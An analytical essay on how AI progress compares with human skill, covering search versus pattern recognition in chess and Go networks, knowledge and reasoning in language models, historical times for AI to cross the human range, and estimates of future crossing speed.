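The network's rating of 2895 is on a different scale from Magnus Carlsen's, so the higher number doesn't show that it plays better. Against other programs on the same website, it was rated only 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses "master" rather than "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings run well above tournament ratings and nobody has tested the networks in long games. The program also had a little help from Stockfish, which sometimes finished games the program was already winning easily. Without Stockfish, it tended to switch between several winning plans.

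Ruoss and colleagues also tested two programs that normally search: AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which plays chess as well as Go, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. All the ratings in this table come from one tournament between programs.

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network rates the position after each legal move | With search (400 simulations) |
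|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds between 440 and 693 rating points. Even 440 points is a big advantage, giving an expected score of 0.93, but the networks play well without search. This supports Chase and Simon's view that recognising patterns can make a player very strong.

However, a network without a search program may still look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks works out future moves within the series of layers that process a position. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. With 4 layers, the network solved 40.5% of the puzzles, and with 16 it solved 81.3%, but 32 layers brought no further gain. The deeper networks may have had room for a few steps of calculation, in which case these experiments remove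 the explicit search but still allow some looking ahead.

Network size mattered less than one might expect. With the same training data, a 30-fold increase from 9 million to 270 million parameters raised the tournament rating by 274 points, from 2025 to 2299. Size also helped only when there were enough training games. When Ruoss and colleagues used just 10,000 games, their larger networks began to overfit, learning details of those particular games instead of patterns that apply to new ones. The problem disappeared with 100,000 games.

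Later networks play better with less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose design reflects how chess pieces move. It has 191 million parameters and reached a rating of 2374 by picking moves directly, using less than 2% of the computation per move of the earlier 270-million-parameter network. It learned from Leela's games against itself, so better training data may account for some of the improvement. The design also added more than 100 points to Leela's rating with search, and Leela later won several tournaments ahead of Stockfish. The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

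Miłosz and colleagues then had Monroe's network practise against itself without search. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it played at least as well as before. A version that practised only puzzles improved most at them but lost about 260 rating points in actual games, so the type of practice evidently matters for machines too.

### Training more or searching more

If search and stored knowledge can both improve play, a developer can choose how much of each to use. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one is needed to replace a given amount of the other in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits the experiment because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

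Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Doubling the computation therefore adds 500 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 150 points, enough to win roughly two games out of three.

Jones then varied the amount of search. On the 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. For example, a program that examined 150 positions per move could examine 10 instead after ten times the training. The saving ends when the program examines only one position per move.

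Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the program plays, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and search takes one unit per game. Ten times the training uses an extra 9 million units and saves 14/15 of a unit per game, so it reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million games. For a single championship match, searching more would take much less computation than training more.

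Hex on a small board is an easy case, since Jones's best networks already played almost perfectly. But later researchers found a similar relationship between training computation and strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, allow a similar trade. Since 2024, developers have also trained them to work through problems in writing before they answer. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this improved early reasoning models' results on maths and science tests as much as giving them about ten times the original training would have. The estimate is rough, with individual figures ranging from 1 to 100 times. In one family of models, about half of the gain came from the reasoning training and half from the longer thinking time. Models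 showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined.

A model can also use extra computation to attempt the same problem many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

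Halving a model's size roughly halves the computation needed for each attempt at a problem. Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time and one half its size solves it 20% of the time. The small model can make two attempts with the computation the large one uses for one, which gives it a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of success. Roberts and colleagues found that when a model gets many attempts, the best use of a fixed training budget is a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rule recommends. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. The advantage also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt is right, which is easy for a sum and hard for a business plan.

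### How much experience does a machine need?

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett writes that AlphaGo took a hundred million games to reach Lee Sedol's level, while Lee had played about 50,000. That would be 2,000 times as much experience. Barnett gives no source for either number, and the published figures for AlphaGo Zero suggest a smaller gap. About halfway through its training run of 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million games by then, or 50 times Lee's total.

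Neither count includes all of the experience. Lee also learned from teachers and studied other people's games. AlphaGo Zero had no teacher, but it ran 1,600 simulations before every move, which comes to about 800 billion over 2.5 million games if a game lasts 200 moves.

Still, people clearly learn far more from each game than programs do. A common reply is that hardly anyone has tried to build game-playing systems that learn from little data. Self-play games cost almost nothing, so developers have had little reason to use fewer of them. AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour, more than Lee is assumed to have played in his whole career.

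The other part of the reply is that game-playing networks are tiny compared with a brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data. The standard formula for language models, which Roberts and colleagues use, makes it possible to see how far this could go:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. A larger model reduces the second term, so it can reach the same total error with less data.

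Suppose that size and data each contribute half of the error above E, and that β is 0.3. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the total error. The network would then need 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10 times less data, which is a large saving but not enough to close a 50-fold gap. Enlarging a network that is much too small for its data could save more, and a better method of learning could change the constants. The overfitting in Ruoss and colleagues' larger chess networks also suggests that size doesn't automatically make up for a lack of experience.

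Machines that learned games in the usual way were much less efficient learners than people, but this is weak evidence about how efficient they could become.

### Facts and reasoning in language models

A game such as Go has simple rules, and a program can generate all the experience it needs. Most professions also require facts about the world that nobody can work out from first principles. Researchers can vary a language model's factual knowledge partly independently of its ability to reason. Because most tasks need both, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats them as ends of a continuum, from recalling information almost unchanged to deriving something new from it.

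A model's factual knowledge depends strongly on its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts such as the year someone founded a little-known museum. Scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variance. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, however, a 2026 model can match a 2023 model ten times its size.

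Li's explanation is that facts can't be compressed the way methods can. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, recording the right one takes log₂(500) ≈ 9 bits, and networks seem to store only 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. A method for solving equations also takes up space, but it works for any number of equations. Similarly, *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that model size explained 81% of the variance in stored factual knowledge but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence.

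Improving a model's reasoning can take very little new storage. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems while allowing only 252 numbers to change. Its average score on six maths tests rose from 32.7 to 45.0. At 4 bytes each, the 252 numbers take up about a kilobyte, less than a page of text. That is too little to hold much new mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from better use of knowledge already in the model.

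*LittleLearner* (2026) compares a model trained only on material suitable for American children up to about age 11 with a twin trained the same way on unfiltered text. The restricted model did well on primary-school questions, but extra computation did not make up for the knowledge it lacked on harder ones. Even with 1,024 attempts at each maths problem for 13- and 14-year-olds, it solved fewer than half as many as its twin.

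Giving a model the knowledge it lacks can help more than training it to reason. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), ordinary models that received relevant facts with each science question did at least 10% better than versions that were trained to reason but didn't receive the facts. The facts came from a stronger reasoning model, whose choice of facts may have given away part of the solution. The versions trained to reason also improved when they received the facts, so knowledge and reasoning were not simply substitutes.

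Developers can also let a model look things up, which is called retrieval. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that a fairly small library provides most of the benefit. In the typical case, a library with about one word or word fragment per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model trained from the start to look facts up instead of memorising them, so that it can be smaller.

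*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that small models were worse than larger ones at using retrieved information, even though they store the least knowledge and so should benefit most from retrieval. This resembles the results on AI assistance for programmers, where beginners sometimes lack the knowledge to use the help well.

A model may store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete a Wikipedia passage, and then whether they could answer differently worded questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking first, they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them. Thinking before answering let them recover 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

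This is consistent with Li, whose hardest questions were about much more obscure facts. But it means that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and that some of the benefit of "reasoning" is better recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) supports this, since training a model to reason about factual questions made it better at answering them, often without a long chain of deduction.

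Reasoning may also consist partly of knowledge. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave models access to a library of worked procedures, which raised their scores on some maths and programming tests. A mathematician who recognises that a problem calls for a particular trick does something similar, and an observer could call it either intelligence or experience.

### What people learned from the machines

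AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Professionals could then study these variations with their own AI programs. If their play improved within a few years, inborn brain differences could hardly be the reason.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a strong AI program would have chosen. The quality of the professionals' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory over Lee. Players also tried more moves not seen in earlier games, and their new moves were better than before.

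Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings the programs often play, since players can learn moves that are new to human games by briefly studying with an AI. That would be narrower than a better understanding of Go, but it is still knowledge. The professionals had already practised for many thousands of hours, so the results also suggest that they had plateaued partly because of the limits of what anyone knew about the game.

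Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such knowledge directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that guided its choice of moves, and kept those that another network could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles based on the same patterns. Some of the gain could be luck, since there were only four players, or familiarity with the type of puzzle. Solving puzzles is also different from winning games, as the network that practised only puzzles showed.

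## How long has AI taken to cross the human range?

Chess has one of the longest records of AI crossing the human range, because programs have played it since the 1950s. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at about 49 years. In 1957, a program played at about 800 Elo, the level of a beginner. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

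AI Impacts has similar figures for Go, for StarCraft (a war game played in real time) and for ImageNet, a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human's | about 49 years |
| Go | By 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | more than 30 years |
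| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat someone who has just learned | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012: a program beats untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 years |

### How the end points change the figures

The computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a chess match in 1997. Many people would end the crossing there, which would make it 40 years long, but AI Impacts doesn't, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. The start date is less certain. The 1957 rating comes from a graph that gives no source, and another graph shows a program rated above 1000 in about 1950.

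Which human programs are compared with matters more than either of these. Programs gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. At that pace, getting from 2200, roughly professional level, to Rybka's 2902 would take only 16 years. After passing people, programs gained another 656 points in the next 14 years, which is much the same rate. Ratings for people and computers are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign in the record that progress changed pace at human level.

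*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, because they didn't play in tournaments. If the first one, written in 1968, already played like a beginner, AI took 49 years to cross the human range, the same as in chess. The end date is more certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of their games, the October version would have beaten him more than half the time.

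These figures measure how long researchers took, not how long a machine trained. AlphaGo Zero passed Lee Sedol's level after a day and a half of training, but researchers had spent decades working out how to build such a program.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) counts 21 years, but both the start and end points have problems. Korzekwa (2020) bases the 1998 start on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The game came out that year, so the crossing could not have started earlier. The 1998 programs played the original game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, had finished around 13th in the championship circuit the year they played, so AI Impacts describes the end point as "high professional" level.

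Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. If a fair contest requires human speed, AlphaStar may not have reached professional level in 2018.

The finding that AI crossed the human range quickly in ImageNet rests on very few people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) tested five untrained people, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The network that won the 2012 contest got about 85% right, so it beat the median but not the best of the five. Of two researchers who had studied the categories, the better one got 5.1% wrong, and a network got 4.5% wrong in 2015. But nobody sorts ImageNet photographs for a living, and someone as good at it as Kasparov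 was at chess might make far fewer errors than that researcher.

ImageNet is the only one of the four that looks like Bostrom's forecast, in which AI takes a long time to reach the human range and then crosses it quickly. Image recognition took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person. Chess was the reverse, because the first complete program already played like a beginner. One reason for the difference may be that almost everyone has practised recognising objects since infancy, so an untrained person is already close to the top of the range.

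In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) used records like these, including about two decades for backgammon, to argue that general AI would also cross the human range slowly. If many separate skills each cross gradually and at different times, an AI that combines them shouldn't cross suddenly. She acknowledged that general AI might work differently from game programs. Language models, which can attempt almost any task that people can put into words, have since provided a test of her argument.

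### Contests in mathematics and programming

Contests give the clearest record for language models, because thousands of people enter them under the same rules. In the table, the AMC 12 is an American school mathematics contest, Codeforces is a website that rates competitive programmers using a system similar to chess ratings, and the ICPC is the main programming contest for university teams.

| Date | Contest | Result |
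|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AMC 12 | GPT-4 scores near the middle of the entrants |
| March 2023 | Codeforces | GPT-4 ranks in the bottom 5% |
| September 2024 | Codeforces | OpenAI's o1 ranks above 89% of competitors |
| December 2024 | Codeforces | OpenAI's o3 ranks above 99% |
| March 2025 | USA Mathematical Olympiad | No leading model tested gets more than 5% of the marks |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind each score 35 out of 42, a gold medal |
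| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Google DeepMind reaches gold-medal level and OpenAI solves all 12 problems; the best human team solves 11 |
| July 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scores 42 out of 42 |

In mathematics, AI went from the middle of the field in a school contest to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 28 months, and to a perfect score there in 40. About one in twelve Olympiad contestants wins gold, and they are already the best students in their countries. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the perfect score was the first by an AI system. In most years at least one student also gets full marks, so the contest can't show whether AI is ahead of the best students or only level with them.

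It is unclear how AI compared with people at the start of the record. GPT-4 did about as well as the average entrant on the AMC 12, but on the AMC 10, an easier contest for younger students, it scored 30 out of 150, which is what random guessing would earn on average.

The jump from 5% in March 2025 to a gold medal in July is also misleading, because the March results came from publicly available models and the July medals came from unreleased experimental ones.

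In competitive programming, AI went from the bottom 5% of competitors to beating the best university team in 30 months. The starting point was GPT-4's rank on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Everyone who competes there can already program, so GPT-4 was already well ahead of an untrained person. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system built for contests, had reached about the middle of the field by generating huge numbers of programs for each problem and filtering them. The date of each stage therefore depends on whether specialised systems are counted or only general-purpose models.

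A contest can rank a model among people only while some people still beat it. Benchmarks can measure progress beyond that point, but they usually don't give a human percentile. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, the best score was 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above what most forecasters expected. The figures for late 2026 are from software engineering benchmarks rather than contests. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164 on its index of these benchmarks, but the index compares models with each other, not with people.

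### Problems that take an expert hours or days

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains unpublished mathematics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

In 2025, Epoch AI tested about forty strong undergraduates and specialists on FrontierMath in a competition at MIT. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, all of which at least one team had also solved.

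The competition had more hard problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%, so Epoch AI suggested a baseline of 30–50%. The adjustment is doubtful, since it also predicts a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, where o4-mini scored 19%.

The best model score then rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. If the baseline is right, AI went from below it to far above it in less than a year and a half.

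Some of this rise came from corrections to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them. If a third of the original answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main set before the correction. That could then mean it solved 75% of the valid problems, and the rise to 94% would still be large, but much smaller than it looks. The MIT teams also worked on uncorrected problems, so their scores may be too low.

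The human baseline is also low because a team of five had only about one person-hour for each problem, while a specialist would normally spend several hours. A number theorist with a free week could presumably solve most of the number theory problems, though probably few of the geometry ones. AI passed the MIT teams before it passed such specialists in their own fields.

FrontierMath problems have known answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best AI model solved six or seven of the ten research problems in First Proof, a challenge run by mathematicians. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no mathematician had solved. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers of new mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians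 who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. By November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) listed a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent achievements.

Hardly anyone expected this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Such results have no human percentile, but a mathematician who had proved even one of the most famous would rank among the best alive. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes a new benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, so people would score zero on it by definition.

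### Physics

In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in different areas. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. One problem asks for a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole, but the published work covers five. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to solve it, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other qualified people would have needed several days.

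GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without internet access it still solved 46. Several more of its answers at first seemed wrong, but in each case the specialists found that the error was in their own solution. Other models did much worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. The date when AI reaches a given level therefore depends on which model is meant.

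The best model now matches world experts in their own areas at what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, calculations that adapt a known method to a new case. It does so across more areas than any one person could. But physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, turn them into calculations, and switch to easier questions when the first ones prove too hard. In the researchers' experience, models are poor at these tasks. They say AI has not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own, though they acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions.

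The test also gives only one date, because nobody ran it on earlier models. Older physics benchmarks can't easily fill the gap. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, published in September 2026, used experts to re-grade the leading benchmarks and found that their evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated them. The re-grading suggests that some low scores from earlier in the year were due to faulty marking.

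### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI has improved faster since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of four measures, then checked which curve best predicted the later results.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

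The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without tools. Companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier data, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. AI companies have targeted both fields, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

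Outside these fields, AI has also nearly caught up with professionals at forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on tournaments between professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting programs. A score of zero means the two sides are tied, and a negative score means the professionals are ahead. The AI team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, fell to −20.0 by the second quarter of 2025, and then recovered to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The difference is no longer statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every program. Progress was uneven, and extrapolating from the 2024 and 2025 results would not have predicted it.

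### Easy for people, hard for machines

The comparisons so far between AI and people use tasks that experts find hard. Kelly and colleagues instead compared them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and kept only questions that some model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once.

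The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also asked how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be 0.97^16 ≈ 61%. The actual figure is higher because a model that fails a question tends to fail it every time.

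About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Longer thinking helped much less with these errors. For one Google model, it raised the share of groups answered perfectly by 42 percentage points in mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 in visual ones.

The exam shows that people and models find different things hard. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. The exam doesn't show that the best models are worse than ordinary people at easy questions. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, which is lower than the models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether people could answer 16 times without a mistake.

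The contrasts are even larger on another visual test, *GestaltBench* (2026), which measures whether a viewer can combine small visual cues into a whole. Seven people averaged 66% and did fairly well on most of the 12 types of puzzle. The best model beat them by 88% to 71% on one type, but scored 18% to their 89% on another. The two leading models in Epoch AI's September comparison also had different strengths, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering.

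Such profiles make it hard to say when AI entered the human range. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, yet models still miscount objects in photographs. Averaging across tasks doesn't solve the problem. A system that is better than 99% of people at half of all tasks and worse than 99% at the other half comes out exactly average, although it is nothing like an average person. The average also depends on the choice of tasks, and each choice gives a different starting date.

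### Was the chart about time?

In 2025, someone on Twitter wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that it made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Chess took about 65% of those 75 years. He also thought that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

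The answer again depends on the end points. The Navier–Stokes solution came 28 months after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, but more than six years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. By the standard that Chandra and colleagues describe, AI has not yet reached Einstein, because he is famous for new physics.

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had nothing to take back. They took the chart to mean only that the differences between people are small compared with what is possible, and to imply nothing about how long AI would take to get from one person's level to another's. One critic, who had called the chart an obvious mistake, accepted this and apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky replied that the critic had been right the first time, and that his own mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

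That settles what Yudkowsky was retracting, but not what the original essay meant. Many people had taken it as a claim about time. Slate Star Codex presented the chart in 2017 as a warning about timelines, and Bostrom had used it to forecast a crossing that would take moments. A former colleague of Yudkowsky's remembers understanding that AI would go from nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky had also written that a fast takeoff would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But he was describing a sudden local leap to AI far smarter than anything else around. Some of those who replied argued that five years of progress in language models can't refute his claim, because no such takeoff has begun.

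Others defended the chart by denying that language models have entered the human range. If the models' abilities come from imitating people, and they still lack something that even the village idiot has, then the crossing hasn't started and could still be sudden. The models' uneven abilities give this some support. But the models that miscount mugs have also solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Anyone who says the crossing hasn't started needs to say in advance what would count as the start.

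## How fast should scaled AI cross the range under each explanation?

Past crossings took from three years to half a century. Predicting the next one requires knowing how quickly developers scale AI up and how much it improves when they do.

Researchers often measure scale in effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. A developer who uses five times as much computation, with methods that need only half as much for the same result, has ten times the effective compute. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM. The time to cross a gap is then

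years = gap in SDs / (SDs gained per OOM × OOMs per year).

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested values for all three in 2025. The best of 2 million professionals is about 5 SDs above the median one, and effective compute grows roughly 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. Greenblatt guesses that each OOM makes AI 1.2 SDs better at a profession, as well as somewhat faster and cheaper to run. Getting from the median professional to the best would then take

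5 / (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 3.5 years.

This leaves out the climb from untrained beginner to median professional, so it covers only the upper part of the human range.

### What is a tenfold increase worth?

The gain per OOM is hard to pin down, and estimates differ by a factor of five.

| Basis of the estimate | SDs per OOM | Time to gain 5 SDs at 1.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on human exams and contests | 1.2 | 3.5 years |
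| AlphaGo Zero's progress during training | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 years |
| Comparison of IQ questions with AI benchmarks | 3.3 | 15 months |
| Brain size and IQ | 6 | 8 months |

Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM rests mainly on tests that both people and models have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school entrance exam and 1.9 on a calculus exam. It had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the gain was roughly 1 SD per OOM. The estimate is a guess about a future in which AI does all AI research, and Greenblatt suspects the current gain is smaller.

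Results from a virology test that human experts also took suggest the same. The best models rose from the 43rd percentile of experts in 2023 to the 94th in April 2025, a gain of about 0.9 SDs a year. At that pace, 5 SDs would take five and a half years.

Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th best player to above the best. That is nearly 2 SDs for less than three times the computation, or about 4 SDs per OOM. But progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and the larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels.

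The estimate of 3.3 SDs per OOM comes from a 2026 forum post. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI's score on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% over about one OOM. If these are the same kind of change, one OOM is worth 50 IQ points, or 50/15 ≈ 3.3 SDs. The post gives a plausible range of 25 to 100 points per OOM, which would put the crossing between seven and a half months and two and a half years.

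But a benchmark is a collection of questions, and its designers choose how hard to make them. If they include some very hard ones, the score will take longer to reach 90% however fast AI improves. Giving models a whole IQ test avoids this problem. On one such test, which its creator keeps offline so that models can't have seen the questions, scores rose by only 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and 2026. At 1.2 OOMs a year that is about 1 SD per OOM, close to Greenblatt's figure. (It may be too low, because a model with uneven abilities fails some easy questions long after it can answer the hard ones.)

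### From brain size to skill

Greenblatt gets the highest estimate by treating a brain's volume as its training computation. Brain volume has an SD of about 12%, so each SD multiplies it by 1.12. It takes about 20 of these steps to multiply it by ten, since 1.12^20 ≈ 10. Each SD of volume goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ, so a tenfold increase would be worth

20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ.

The true figure may be lower for several reasons. When developers have ten times the computation, they usually put part of it toward training on more data, so the network grows only about threefold. That halves the figure to 3. Larger brains may also have more synapses (connections between neurons) per unit of volume. If 12% more volume means 19% more synapses, the estimate falls to about 4, though Greenblatt gives 5. Harmful mutations might also make brains both smaller and less capable, in which case some of the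 apparent benefit of size would come from having fewer such mutations.

A larger brain doesn't give a person more experience, but developers can enlarge a network and its training data together, which should help more than enlarging the network alone.

The calculation also extends a trend among humans far beyond the human range. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. At 0.3 SDs for every 12% difference in size, that would account for only 44 IQ points, which is surely far too little. Either size matters more outside the human range, or the brain's design matters as well.

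Even if a tenfold increase did add 6 SDs of IQ, it would not add 6 SDs of skill. If IQ and skill correlate at r, people who are one SD higher in IQ are on average only r SDs higher in skill. So

SDs of skill per OOM = 6 × r.

| Correlation between IQ and skill | SDs of skill per OOM | Time to gain 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the older estimates for job performance) | 3.0 | 17 months |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 years |
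| 0.2 (recent studies of job performance) | 1.2 | 3.5 years |
| 0.1 (adult chess players) | 0.6 | 6.9 years |

A correlation of 0.2 gives the same result as Greenblatt's estimate from exams. The match is partly luck, since the true correlation could easily be higher among people who had all been free to enter the profession. But the same correction cuts the estimate of 3.3 to about 1 if the correlation is 0.3. Most of the disagreement between eight months and several years therefore comes from counting SDs of IQ as SDs of skill.

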